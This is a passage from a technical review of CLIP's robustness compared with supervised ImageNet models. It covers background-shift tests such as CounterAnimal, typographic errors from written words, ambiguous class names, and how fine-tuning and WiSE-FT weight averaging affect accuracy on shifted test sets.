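| ViT-L/14, CLIP on DataComp | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| VGG-11, supervised | 73.4 | 56.1 | 17.3 |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 |
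| ViT-B/32, supervised | 79.8 | 64.4 | 15.5 |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L, supervised | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

*(Averages over the 45 classes. All CLIP models are zero-shot.)*

Every model does worse on the hard photographs, but the supervised models usually lose less accuracy than CLIP models with the same image encoder. The project's web page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, calls ImageNet models "more robust than CLIPs", but in the paper, Wang, Lin and colleagues limit the claim to the spurious features that CounterAnimal captures.

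Part of the gap arises because CLIP is less accurate to begin with, and less accurate models tend to lose more points on the hard photographs whatever their training. The gap is smaller between models with similar accuracy on the easy photographs. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 does about as well as the supervised VGG-11 on both easy and hard photographs. Among more accurate models, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 is slightly better than the supervised ViT-B/16 on easy photographs but nearly 5 points worse on hard ones.

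### Larger models and cleaner data

Larger CLIP models lost less accuracy. Among those trained on LAION-2B, the drop was 24.2 points for ViT-B/32, 16.0 for ViT-L/14 and 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14, the largest. Adding data of the same kind helped much less. For ViT-B/16, moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B reduced the drop only from 20.9 points to 20.0.

More strictly filtered data made a bigger difference. The same ViT-B/16 lost 16.1 points when trained on DataComp and 14.4 when trained on a collection selected by Data Filtering Networks, which are models trained to pick good image-text pairs. A ViT-H/14 trained on a larger collection selected the same way lost 6.6 points, the smallest drop of any CLIP model. That is less than ConvNeXt-L lost, so the supervised models' advantage does not extend to the best CLIP models.

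Higher accuracy alone could produce some of these improvements. Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using effective robustness, which adjusts for accuracy, and again found that model size and data quality mattered more than the number of images.

### How much the selection decides

CounterAnimal's selection is milder than ImageNet-A's because it was done by whole backgrounds instead of individual photographs. The CLIP model used to choose the backgrounds recognizes 37% of the hard group, while a ResNet-50 scores close to zero on ImageNet-A. But the hard groups average only about 130 photographs per class. With groups that small, chance can produce a 5-point difference in accuracy, especially when researchers pick the best and worst of several backgrounds.

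The results show some of this overfitting. Replacing the single template with OpenAI's 80 templates cut the selecting model's drop from 30.2 to 23.5 points without changing its weights. For beavers, a ViT-B/16 trained on the same LAION images was 9 points more accurate on the supposedly hard background. Still, the supervised models generally had smaller drops than the CLIP models, even when the CLIP models used all 80 templates.

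A second version of the test, CounterAnimal-I, gives a better idea of how much the results depend on the selection. It appears to use the same procedure with an ImageNet model, probably ResNet-50, which has the largest drop of any supervised model on this version. The next table compares OpenAI's CLIP models with supervised models on both versions. None of these CLIP models was used in the selection.

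| Image encoder | CounterAnimal, CLIP | CounterAnimal, supervised | CounterAnimal-I, CLIP | CounterAnimal-I, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.3 | 15.4 | 18.3 | 27.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 19.1 | 13.6 | 21.0 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 23.5 | 15.5 | 19.8 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16.5 | 10.0 | 17.1 | 18.4 |

*(Drop from easy to hard photographs, in points.)*

The order reverses on CounterAnimal-I for all four encoders. On average, CLIP loses 7 points more than the supervised models on CounterAnimal but 4 points less on CounterAnimal-I. So results on CounterAnimal cannot show that ImageNet models generally rely less on backgrounds, just as results on ImageNet-A cannot show that CLIP is generally better with difficult photographs.

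Most of the change comes from the supervised models, whose average drop rises from 14 to 23 points. OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 20 points on both versions. This fits Geirhos and colleagues' proposal that models trained on the same photographs learn the same shortcuts. CounterAnimal's backgrounds were chosen using the LAION model. OpenAI's models were trained on different images, so they may share fewer of that model's weaknesses.

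In nine classes that Wang, Lin and colleagues list side by side, the easy background is the same in both versions for eight, but the hard one usually differs. Ostriches, for example, are easy on the ground in both versions, but their hard background is water in CounterAnimal and rock in CounterAnimal-I. Both kinds of model therefore seem to do well in many of the same typical settings and have trouble with different unusual ones, although some of the differences may be due to chance.

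### The contrastive loss and backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues also used a simplified mathematical model to ask whether CLIP's loss could prevent this reliance. Each image has a class y, either +1 or −1, and two features. The first, which stands for the animal, has mean y and variance σ². The second, which stands for the background, has mean μa and variance s². The value a equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. A linear version of CLIP learns from such images and matching captions. When the background contradicts the class, its error rate is at least about 1 − Φ(κ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

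κ = (σ² + 2 − 2μp) / √( (1 + σ²)²σ² + (2μp − 1)²s² )

The result requires p to be close to 1 and the background signal to be strong, with μ at least (σ² + 2)/2. With σ = 1, s = 0.5, μ = 2 and p ≈ 1, κ is −0.4 and the model gets at least 66% of the contradictory images wrong. So a model trained to match images with captions can still learn the background if the background goes with the caption almost every time and is easier to detect than the animal.

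They then fine-tuned OpenAI's models on artificial images of nine kinds of object, each with its own background colour in 80% of the training images. At test time, the colours no longer matched the classes. CLIP's contrastive loss gave no meaningful advantage over an ordinary classification loss, even when the captions named the background colour. This result agrees with Fang and colleagues' finding that the loss contributes little to CLIP's robustness, and it gives no evidence that the loss makes the problem worse.

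### Whether the background causes the drop

Animals on unusual backgrounds may be harder to recognize for reasons other than the background. A vulture in a tree has folded wings and may be partly behind branches, while one in the sky shows its outline. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested the background's effect by removing it. They used a segmentation network to outline every object in a photograph. For each object, they painted everything else grey, cropped the picture to the object and enlarged it. They then used CLIP's prediction for the version in which it gave the correct label the highest probability. If the background alone caused the drop, the gap between easy and hard photographs should have disappeared.

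Isolating the animals from their backgrounds shrank the CounterAnimal gap for a CLIP ViT-L/14 from 15.0 to 8.5 points. The procedure used the correct label to choose the outline, but a method that did without the label left a similar gap of 8.8 points. On Waterbirds, a test that combines birds with land or water backgrounds, the same procedure raised accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background from 83.6% to 96.0%. The remaining CounterAnimal gap therefore doesn't simply mean that the isolation failed. More than half of the original gap seems to come from the animals' appearance or something else that isolation leaves in place. The background's share may be smaller than the 6.5-point reduction suggests, because cropping also makes small animals larger.

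The gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points for AlphaCLIP, a modified CLIP that takes the outline as an additional input. This is weaker evidence against the background explanation, because AlphaCLIP still receives the whole photograph and may keep using the background.

*Concept Regions Matter* raises a second objection, based on which parts of a photograph lead CLIP to a wrong answer. The method groups similar image patches, blocks the model from using each group in turn, and measures how much this reduces the similarity between the image and the predicted class name. An error counts as background-driven if the patches that matter most lie mainly in the background. GPT-4o then judges whether the predicted and correct classes look alike.

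A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Only 6.2% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.3% of those on hard ones were background-driven, while about 60% were confusions between similar classes, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. Background-driven errors thus affected about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, and this increase accounts for roughly a tenth of the 14.5-point gap in error rates.

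Another result from Wang, Lin and colleagues fits the emphasis on similar classes. The accuracy drop for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 shrinks from 15.1 points to 2.9 if the right class only has to be among the model's top five choices. The model still ranks the right animal near the top on most of the hard photographs it misses.

However, sorting errors in this way probably understates the background's role. Water can help CLIP distinguish the water ouzel from similar birds. Without the water, CLIP may mistake the ouzel for another species, which the method would classify as a confusion between similar classes. Yet the background would have caused the difference in accuracy by making the easy photographs easier to classify. This may explain why Rubinstein and colleagues attribute more of the gap to backgrounds.

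### Varying one thing at a time

*Concept Regions Matter* tested CLIP on scale and viewpoint using altered images from COVAR, a set of 396,000 images designed to separate the effects of such changes. COVAR starts from 50 photographs in each of 33 ImageNet classes, including animals and vehicles. An image-editing model placed each object on 20 backgrounds, and further edits produced the other changes. In a check reported in the paper's supplement, people rated the edited images 4.86 out of 5 on average for preserving the main object.

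Changing only the background of the original photographs lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 by an average of 24 points. The drop was little or nothing for three classes and more than 50 points for three others. CLIP therefore does depend on backgrounds, even if CounterAnimal overstates how much. Some of the loss may come from artificial-looking edits or implausible scenes, such as an animal in a kitchen.

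The next table shows six of the 18 CLIP-type models tested. DFN-5B is the larger collection selected by Data Filtering Networks.

| Model | Accuracy, new background (%) | Accuracy, size also changed (%) | Accuracy, viewpoint also changed (%) | Background-driven errors, new background (%) | Background-driven errors, size also changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 47.9 | 22.1 | 21.8 | 14.0 | 38.2 |
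| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 56.5 | 28.3 | 26.7 | 17.1 | 30.1 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 59.7 | 30.1 | 32.2 | 16.9 | 35.5 |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp | 62.2 | 32.6 | 30.3 | 15.7 | 30.2 |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 61.6 | 33.5 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 32.7 |
| ViT-H/14 (378 pixels), DFN-5B | 65.2 | 39.3 | 36.7 | 15.9 | 30.4 |

*(The last two columns give background-driven errors as a share of all errors.)*

Changing the size or viewpoint as well lowered these models' scores by another 26 to 32 points. Changing the size roughly doubled the share of background-driven errors, while changing the viewpoint barely affected it. Models can therefore make errors that involve the background when a photograph shows a small animal, even if the background is typical for that animal.

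The results on larger models are less encouraging than CounterAnimal's. Of the two models trained on LAION-2B, the larger ViT-bigG/14 was more accurate than ViT-L/14, but both made background-driven errors on about 6.8% of the images with new backgrounds. The ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp made such errors on 5.9%, which is consistent with a modest benefit from cleaner data.

Researchers still use CounterAnimal to study backgrounds. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) includes it among its datasets for testing methods that remove unwanted concepts from image features. If much of CounterAnimal's gap has causes other than the background, even a method that removed the background from the features perfectly would leave part of the gap.

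### Different spurious features or fewer

Tests that weren't built from CLIP's mistakes also show that it relies on backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that on the Waterbirds dataset, OpenAI's CLIP recognized 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land. Colour can also mislead CLIP. In a 2026 test, one CLIP model's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 51.3% on fruit in unusual colours. The colour figures are for CLIP alone, so they don't show whether it depends on colour more or less than a supervised ImageNet model.

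Direct comparisons of CLIP with supervised models give mixed results. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added noise only to the parts of photographs that contain a known spurious feature. When the noise was added to the background of loggerhead turtle photographs, accuracy fell by 74 points for a supervised ResNet-50, 54 for a CLIP ViT-B/32 and 31 for a supervised ViT-B/32. At least for this one class, CLIP looks better or worse depending on which supervised network it is compared with.

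The two kinds of model probably share many spurious features. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models, including CLIP, on photographs with strong and weak spurious cues. The models tended to lose the most accuracy on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs. Tu and colleagues likewise found zero-shot CLIP about as robust to unusual backgrounds as other models of equal accuracy.

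There is some evidence that CLIP depends on fewer spurious features. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was better than linear classifiers at distinguishing real images of a class from images that contain only a misleading cue. But the misleading images included 50 known dataset-specific artifacts as well as cases found automatically in CLIP, so the choice of images may again have influenced the result.

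The evidence that web-trained and supervised ImageNet models rely on different spurious features is stronger than the evidence that either kind relies on fewer. Each kind loses more accuracy than the other when the backgrounds were selected using errors made by models of its own kind, and neither has a consistent advantage across the tests. Running supervised ImageNet models on COVAR would give a fairer comparison, because COVAR's backgrounds were not selected using any model's errors. However, its objects come from ImageNet photographs, which could still favour the supervised models.

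## Written words and ambiguous class names

Backgrounds can mislead both kinds of model, but learning with language causes two other kinds of error. CLIP can mistake a word written in a picture for the object it names, and an ambiguous class name can lead to a wrong answer in zero-shot classification.

### An apple labelled "iPod"

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) had CLIP classify photographs of everyday objects with handwritten labels on them. CLIP classified an apple labelled "iPod" as an iPod. They had already found units in CLIP's image encoder that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. One responds to Spider-Man in costume, comic drawings of him and the word "spider". If such a unit contributes to a class's score, the written word can raise that score much as the object would.

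CLIP's loss rewards this kind of reading. Recognizing the name on a shop's sign helps match a photograph of the shop with its caption, because the caption may repeat the name and the other captions in the batch probably don't. A supervised ImageNet model only has to tell 1,000 classes apart, and most photographs of geese or fungi contain no useful writing. It might learn the look of a brand name that often appears on one kind of product, but its training does little to reward reading in general.

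Models can learn about writing without captions, as Web-DINO's gains on reading questions showed. But a model trained only on images is less likely to connect the word "pizza" with pictures of pizza.

Goh and colleagues measured the effect by adding text at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs. They classified the photographs with a linear classifier fitted to CLIP's image features. The classifier got 74.2% right before they added the text.

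| Added text | Intended wrong class | Pixels changed (%) | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.6 | 95.4 |
| shark | great white shark | 8.3 | 62.2 |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4 | 46.5 |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 7.0 | 36.4 |

These rates are probably higher than they would be for arbitrary words, because the researchers had searched for text that worked well. But the added words also changed the answers of the linear classifier, which did not use the text encoder, so the problem lies in the image features as well as in zero-shot testing.

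The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that OpenAI thinks this weakness is specific to CLIP and comes from training on text and images together. The explanation is plausible, but the published success rates cover only CLIP, with no supervised ImageNet model for comparison.

### Handwritten notes in real photographs

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on 1,162 photographs of objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words. For comparison, the researchers made a clean copy of each photograph by painting over the writing in the note's colour.

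Each model chose between two texts, the name of the object and the word on the note, so guessing would score 50%. Across 99 vision-language models, including many versions of CLIP, the handwriting lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points.

| Model | Training data | Clean copy (%) | Handwritten word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI's | 97.8 | 36.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 99.1 | 40.1 |
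| ViT-L/14 | CommonPool | 99.5 | 74.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 98.5 | 74.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7 | 69.2 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 99.4 | 70.9 |
| ViT-B/16, SigLIP | WebLI | 99.2 | 81.4 |

*(CommonPool is the web collection from which DataComp's developers selected their data. SigLIP is a CLIP-type model with a modified loss.)*

When shown pictures such as a clock beside a note that reads "taxi", OpenAI's models chose the written word more often than the object. The test makes this error unusually easy because the written word is always one of the two possible answers, and neither answer describes the whole picture. On ImageNet, writing can cause an error only if it brings the image closer to one of the other 999 class names, so the drops in accuracy on this test are not estimates of CLIP's ImageNet errors.

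Accuracy on the handwritten notes depended heavily on training data, ranging from 68.4% to 91.8% among ten ViT-B/16 models that OpenCLIP's developers had trained on different collections. A model trained on an unfiltered part of CommonPool scored 88.7%. When the developers kept only the pairs with high matching scores from OpenAI's ViT-L/14, accuracy fell to 71.2%. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that this filter passes on the weakness of OpenAI's model. It may do so by favouring pictures in which the words of the caption are visible. A model trained on LAION-400M, which was also filtered with CLIP, scored 69.0%.

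More training data did not help. Training on LAION-2B gave almost the same result as training on LAION-400M, and a model trained on the larger DataComp collection scored 68.4%, compared with 80.1% for one trained on a smaller collection. Some of the models least misled by writing in images may simply have learned less about written words.

Model size had no noticeable effect across the 99 models. Patch size seemed to matter more. Among models trained on LAION-2B, ViT-B/32 did best, while three of the four models with the smallest patches scored only 62% to 63%, possibly because smaller patches make handwriting easier to recognize. The fourth, the very large ViT-bigG/14, scored 70.9%.

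The image encoder can keep information about the object even when it picks up the word. LLaVA, a family of systems that answer questions about pictures, uses a version of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 that scores 33.9% by itself. LLaVA scored about 58% with a language model of 7 or 13 billion parameters and 84.9% with one of 34 billion. The encoder's output must therefore contain enough information to identify most of the objects. However, LLaVA receives separate features for the patches of an image, so the single embedding that CLIP uses for classification may contain less. GPT-4o scored 96.8%, only 2.7 points below its result on the clean copies.

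### Names that point to the wrong thing

Zero-shot CLIP can also misclassify a picture that contains no writing, because of the text used to represent the class. The clearest case is the two ImageNet classes called "crane", which get the same score for every image if the bare word represents both. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that "maillot" also appears in two class names, one for dancers' tights and one for a swimsuit.

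An ambiguous name can cause errors even if only one class uses it. In an invented example, each embedding has three numbers. The first represents wading birds in general, the second represents the features that distinguish cranes from other birds, and the third represents construction machines. A photograph of a crane (the bird) has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0).

| Text | Text embedding | Similarity to the photograph |
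|---|---|---|
| "heron" | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| "crane" | (0.48, 0.36, 0.80) | 0.60 |
| "crane, a wading bird" | (0.72, 0.54, 0.44) | 0.90 |

With the bare class names, CLIP labels a photograph of a crane (the bird) "heron", because much of the text embedding for "crane" reflects the machine. With the longer name, it labels the photograph correctly, although the image embedding has not changed. A linear classifier could also avoid the mistake by learning from photographs of cranes which direction separates them from herons.

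Compound names cause a related problem. Part of the text embedding for "Egyptian cat" may come from "Egyptian", so a picture of Egyptian art could score highly without showing a cat. Names can also be ambiguous. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (Ge, Ren and colleagues, 2022) reports that, of all ImageNet class names, "fig" had the highest average similarity to images, and suggests this may be because CLIP's training captions often used "fig" as an abbreviation for "figure".

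Other datasets have similar problems. *Leveraging Cross-Modal Neighbor Representation for Improved CLIP Classification* (2024) recommends changing "bass" to "bass fish" and "Bombay" to "Bombay Cat". *Learning to Name Classes for Vision and Language Models* (2023) found that "rickshaw" was a better description of the vehicles labelled "tricycle" in a dataset of driving scenes.

### Tracing errors to components of the image embedding

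*From What to How* looked for such failures systematically. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each image embedding as a weighted sum of at most 64 components out of a learned set of 30,000. Many components correspond to something recognizable, such as a watermark or a car logo. If y is the similarity between an image and a class name, and a is the weight of a component, the component's contribution is

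R = a × ∂y/∂a

This approximates how much the similarity would fall without the component. For each ImageNet class, the researchers calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every component's contribution on about 200 photographs of that class. They then took images of other classes that were unusually similar to the class name and flagged components for which

(R − μ) / σ > 3

A flagged component contributes far more to a misclassified image's score than it normally does for the class. The researchers inspected the flagged components of a CLIP ViT-B/16 and sorted 232 failures into four groups.

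AUC measures how serious the failures were. It is the chance that a real image of the class scores higher than a misleading one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows how much the AUC rose with better text.

| Cause of failure | Cases | Gain from fuller class names | Gain from sentence templates | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words with several meanings | 76 | +0.135 | +0.020 | +0.151 |
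| Compound names | 78 | +0.060 | −0.001 | +0.055 |
| Writing in the image | 21 | +0.068 | +0.063 | +0.117 |
| Spurious visual features | 57 | −0.001 | −0.002 | −0.005 |

*(Standard errors range from 0.01 to 0.04.)*

Fuller names helped most with words that have several meanings, as expected if the text embedding is at fault. For those words, the real image came out ahead in about 15 more of every 100 comparisons when both changes were used. Better text also reduced errors caused by writing in the image, although those errors start in the image features. It made no difference to errors caused by spurious visual features.

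The study also compared zero-shot CLIP with linear classifiers fitted to the same image embeddings. CLIP did better on images with spurious features but clearly worse on those with ambiguous class names or written words. Larger CLIP models did better overall, though they were also trained on different data.

The advantage on spurious features arises because CLIP's class vectors come from text, while a linear classifier can learn any cue that accompanies a class in the labelled photographs. In a medical test, a linear classifier fitted to a CLIP model's features learned to treat red colouring as a sign that a skin lesion was not melanoma. Adding red to the pictures lowered its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9%.

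These cases probably exaggerate CLIP's weakness with ambiguous class names and written words, because the researchers found them by looking for images that misled zero-shot CLIP.

Selection may also explain why writing misled linear classifiers less here than in the experiment by Goh and colleagues. They had searched for words that would mislead a linear classifier, whereas the images here had misled CLIP's text-based scores.

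### How many errors better names remove

Ge and colleagues estimated how much class names matter for CLIP's ImageNet accuracy. Using bare class names, a CLIP ViT-B/16 got 64.2% of the photographs right. The correct class was among its top five answers for 89.4%, including about 70% of the photographs it got wrong. Those errors were not necessarily caused by the class names, since supervised models also confuse similar classes. But some names were clearly a problem. CLIP labelled 91% of the screws "metal nail", apparently because that name contains the word "metal" and "screw" does not. It also labelled many hot-air balloons "airship" when the class name was just "balloon".

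Ge and colleagues added broader and narrower terms from WordNet to the class names, such as "hot-air balloon" for "balloon". They did this only for photographs on which CLIP's answer changed when they used a different sentence template or mirrored the picture. Accuracy on these photographs rose from 21.6% to 38.7%.

| Text used by CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Reduction in errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
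| Bare class names | 64.2 | – |
| Added WordNet terms | 67.8 | 10 |
| 80 sentence templates | 68.5 | 12 |
| Both | 68.9 | 13 |

*(The last column is a calculation.)*

The added terms and the templates correct many of the same errors, so using both helps little more than using the templates alone. Longer descriptions can help in individual cases. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) gives an example in which a description of the typical landscape changed the answer for a lakeshore from "fountain" to the correct class.

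Renaming a single class can greatly change a model's accuracy on it. Kisel and colleagues tested an OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 that scores 84.6% on ImageNet. With the original name "sorrel", it recognized none of the horses in that class, but with OpenAI's replacement, "common sorrel horse", it recognized 98%. They then improved some of OpenAI's names by trial and error. Changing "coffeemaker" to "coffeepot" raised accuracy on that class from 48% to 84%. It also helped raise accuracy on espresso machines from 50% to 72%, although their name stayed the same, because the model may assign the same images to either class.

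Changing the class name "canoe" to "kayak" raised CLIP's accuracy on that class from 48% to 100%. This corrected a fault in ImageNet rather than in CLIP, since all the validation photographs in the class show kayaks. The five largest gains from the researchers' new names together add less than 0.2 points to overall accuracy, because each class contains only 50 of the 50,000 validation photographs.

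A linear classifier fitted to the same image features removes more errors than any of these changes to the text. In Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' study, it removed about a third of the zero-shot errors of both the smaller and the larger CLIP model. Better wording could probably remove at most about that many, because CLIP's text embeddings also act as a linear classifier on the image features. The true limit may be lower, since the fitted classifier also learns which labels ImageNet's annotators tended to choose.

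The remaining two thirds of the errors must have other causes, such as weak image features, very similar classes or faulty labels. But the final step accounts for more of the difference between CLIP and a supervised model than of CLIP's errors as a whole. For both CLIP models, the fitted classifier more than halved the share of photographs that only the ResNet-50 got right.

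## What fine-tuning on ImageNet does to CLIP's errors

Fitting a linear classifier to CLIP's image features reduces its zero-shot errors on ImageNet but adds errors on drawings and other unusual images. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) lists Radford and colleagues' results for their best model. ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.2% to 85.4%, while average accuracy on the five shifted sets fell from 73.3% to 71.8%. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ImageNet-V2 and fell by 2 to 5 points on each of the other four.

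Only the class vectors changed in this test, so CLIP's features for a drawing of a banana were the same before and after. But a class vector fitted to photographs of bananas can give weight to skin texture, which drawings may lack.

Full fine-tuning also adjusts the image encoder. Wortsman and colleagues ran both versions on the same CLIP model, a ViT-L/14.

| Test set | Zero-shot (%) | Linear classifier (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
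|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 65.4 |

Full fine-tuning gains only one more point on ImageNet than the linear classifier, but loses another 5.5 points on ImageNet-R and 10.7 on ImageNet-A. Most of the lost accuracy on these two sets therefore comes from changes to the encoder, whereas most of the loss on sketches comes from the new class vectors.

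### Why the loss is selective

Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Robustness*, report a similar pattern for two smaller CLIP models.

| Test set | ViT-B/16, zero-shot (%) | ViT-B/16, fine-tuned (%) | ViT-B/32, zero-shot (%) | ViT-B/32, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.4 | 81.3 | 63.4 | 74.9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9 | 70.6 | 56.5 | 63.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 | 60.9 |
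| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3 | 45.1 | 41.4 | 43.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 50.1 | 36.6 | 32.7 | 22.5 |

Fine-tuning on ImageNet improves both ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 on ImageNet-V2 and makes them much worse on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Their results differ on sketches, where ViT-B/32 gains two points. That gain is doubtful because the results table gives the same accuracy, 43.34%, for another fine-tuning method, and one of the two entries may be a copying error. Results also differ on eight unrelated datasets, where fine-tuning raised the average by 6.6 points for ViT-B/16 and lowered it by 2.1 for ViT-B/32.

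ImageNet-V2 is an exception because it repeats ImageNet's procedure, with photographs from similar sources and similar labeling habits. A model that learns to tell ImageNet's terriers apart, or learns which object ImageNet's annotators tend to name in a crowded photograph, can use that knowledge on ImageNet-V2. That knowledge helps much less with drawings and toys, where accuracy also suffers from whatever the model loses in fitting the photographs.

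Even on ImageNet-V2, fine-tuning removes what was unusual about CLIP. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* gives the line that relates the two accuracies for ordinary ImageNet models:

logit(ImageNet-V2 accuracy) = 0.92 × logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 0.49

The zero-shot ViT-B/16 scores 68.4% on ImageNet. At that accuracy, the line for ordinary ImageNet models predicts about 55.5% on ImageNet-V2, and the model scores 6 points higher. After fine-tuning, it scores 70.6% on ImageNet-V2, almost exactly the 70.4% that the line predicts from its new ImageNet accuracy. The same calculation for Radford and colleagues' linear classifier also gives an effective robustness of 6 points before fitting and none afterwards.

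Part of this change may reflect the choice of reference test, because fine-tuning gives CLIP the advantage on ImageNet that supervised models already had. Shi and colleagues identified this problem. But the choice of reference test cannot explain why CLIP's raw accuracy falls on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

### The course of fine-tuning

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned JFT-pretrained BiT models on ImageNet and tested them after every epoch. The models' effective robustness rose, peaked and then declined, although their accuracy kept improving on both ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. By the end of fine-tuning, effective robustness had vanished on ImageNet-V2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. A network trained from random weights showed no significant effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 at any stage.

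The peak is partly due to how effective robustness is calculated. On the line above, a model with equal accuracy on both tests would have an effective robustness of 12 points if that accuracy were 50%, but only 8 if it were 90%. Andreassen and colleagues therefore also calculated how much of the expected gap between the two tests each model closed. This share mostly declined during fine-tuning, so fine-tuning does reduce robustness. For the 2026 ViT-B/16, the share fell from about half to 2%.

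These BiT models trained only a new final layer on fixed features, so robustness can disappear without any change to the encoder. The pattern also doesn't require captions, since BiT learned from class labels. When the researchers skipped fine-tuning and mapped BiT's JFT classes to ImageNet's, BiT matched zero-shot CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, at an ImageNet accuracy about 5 points lower.

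One experiment on a small network counts against the idea that fine-tuning reduces robustness because the model forgets its pretraining data. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. When they mixed ImageNet photographs into the fine-tuning data, its ImageNet accuracy fell only to 63%, but it was no more robust on a shifted version of CIFAR-10.

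### Training the final layer first

In 2022, Ananya Kumar and colleagues proposed another explanation, which they called feature distortion. Fine-tuning usually starts with an untrained final layer, which makes large errors. Training reduces these errors by changing the final layer and the encoder together. This changes the features of the training photographs much more than those of very different images. The final layer then fits the new features of the training photographs but not the mostly unchanged features of the other images.

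An invented example with single numbers shows the effect. Suppose the encoder gives photographs of a class the feature p and drawings of it the feature d. The final layer multiplies the feature by a weight v, and the correct score is 1. Pretraining has already produced p = d = 1. Fine-tuning on photographs alone repeats two small updates with step size η:

v ← v − η (vp − 1) p

p ← p − η (vp − 1) v

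Training includes no drawings, so d stays at 1. If v starts at 0.1, training ends with v ≈ 0.79 and p ≈ 1.27. The photographs then score 0.79 × 1.27 ≈ 1, but the drawings score only 0.79.

Kumar and colleagues' remedy is to train the final layer first, with the encoder fixed, and then fine-tune both together. In the example, the first step brings v to 1 while p is still 1. The error is then zero, so the second step changes nothing, and drawings also score 1. In a real network, some error remains after the first step, so the encoder still changes, but probably less than it would without that step.

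Feature distortion from a badly matched final layer explains only part of the accuracy CLIP loses on the shifted sets. Wortsman and colleagues started full fine-tuning from the zero-shot class vectors, which already fit the encoder's features, and average accuracy on those sets still fell by 4.8 points, so a badly matched final layer can't have caused that drop. Feature distortion also can't explain the losses from training only a linear classifier, because that left the features unchanged.

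### Averaging the weights

The remedy that Wortsman and colleagues propose, WiSE-FT, leaves fine-tuning as it is and corrects the result afterwards. It takes the zero-shot model and the fine-tuned model, which have the same architecture, and averages each weight in one with the corresponding weight in the other:

θ = (1 − α) θ_zero-shot + α θ_fine-tuned

With α = 0 the result is the zero-shot model, and with α = 1 it is the fine-tuned one. If only the final layer was fine-tuned, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores for each class, as in an ensemble. If the encoder changed too, this equivalence no longer holds, and averaging two unrelated networks normally gives a model no better than chance. Averaging apparently works here because fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot weights and stays close enough to them that accuracy remains high at every point between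 the two models. Why this happens is still an open question.

| Version of CLIP ViT-L/14 | ImageNet (%) | Average of five shifted sets (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 | 38 |
| Linear classifier | 85.2 | 72.6 | 27 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2 | 68.6 | 21 |
| WiSE-FT with linear classifier, α = 0.5 | 83.7 | 75.9 | 32 |
| WiSE-FT with full fine-tuning, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 28 |

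*(The last column is a calculation from the line that Crabbé and colleagues fitted.)*

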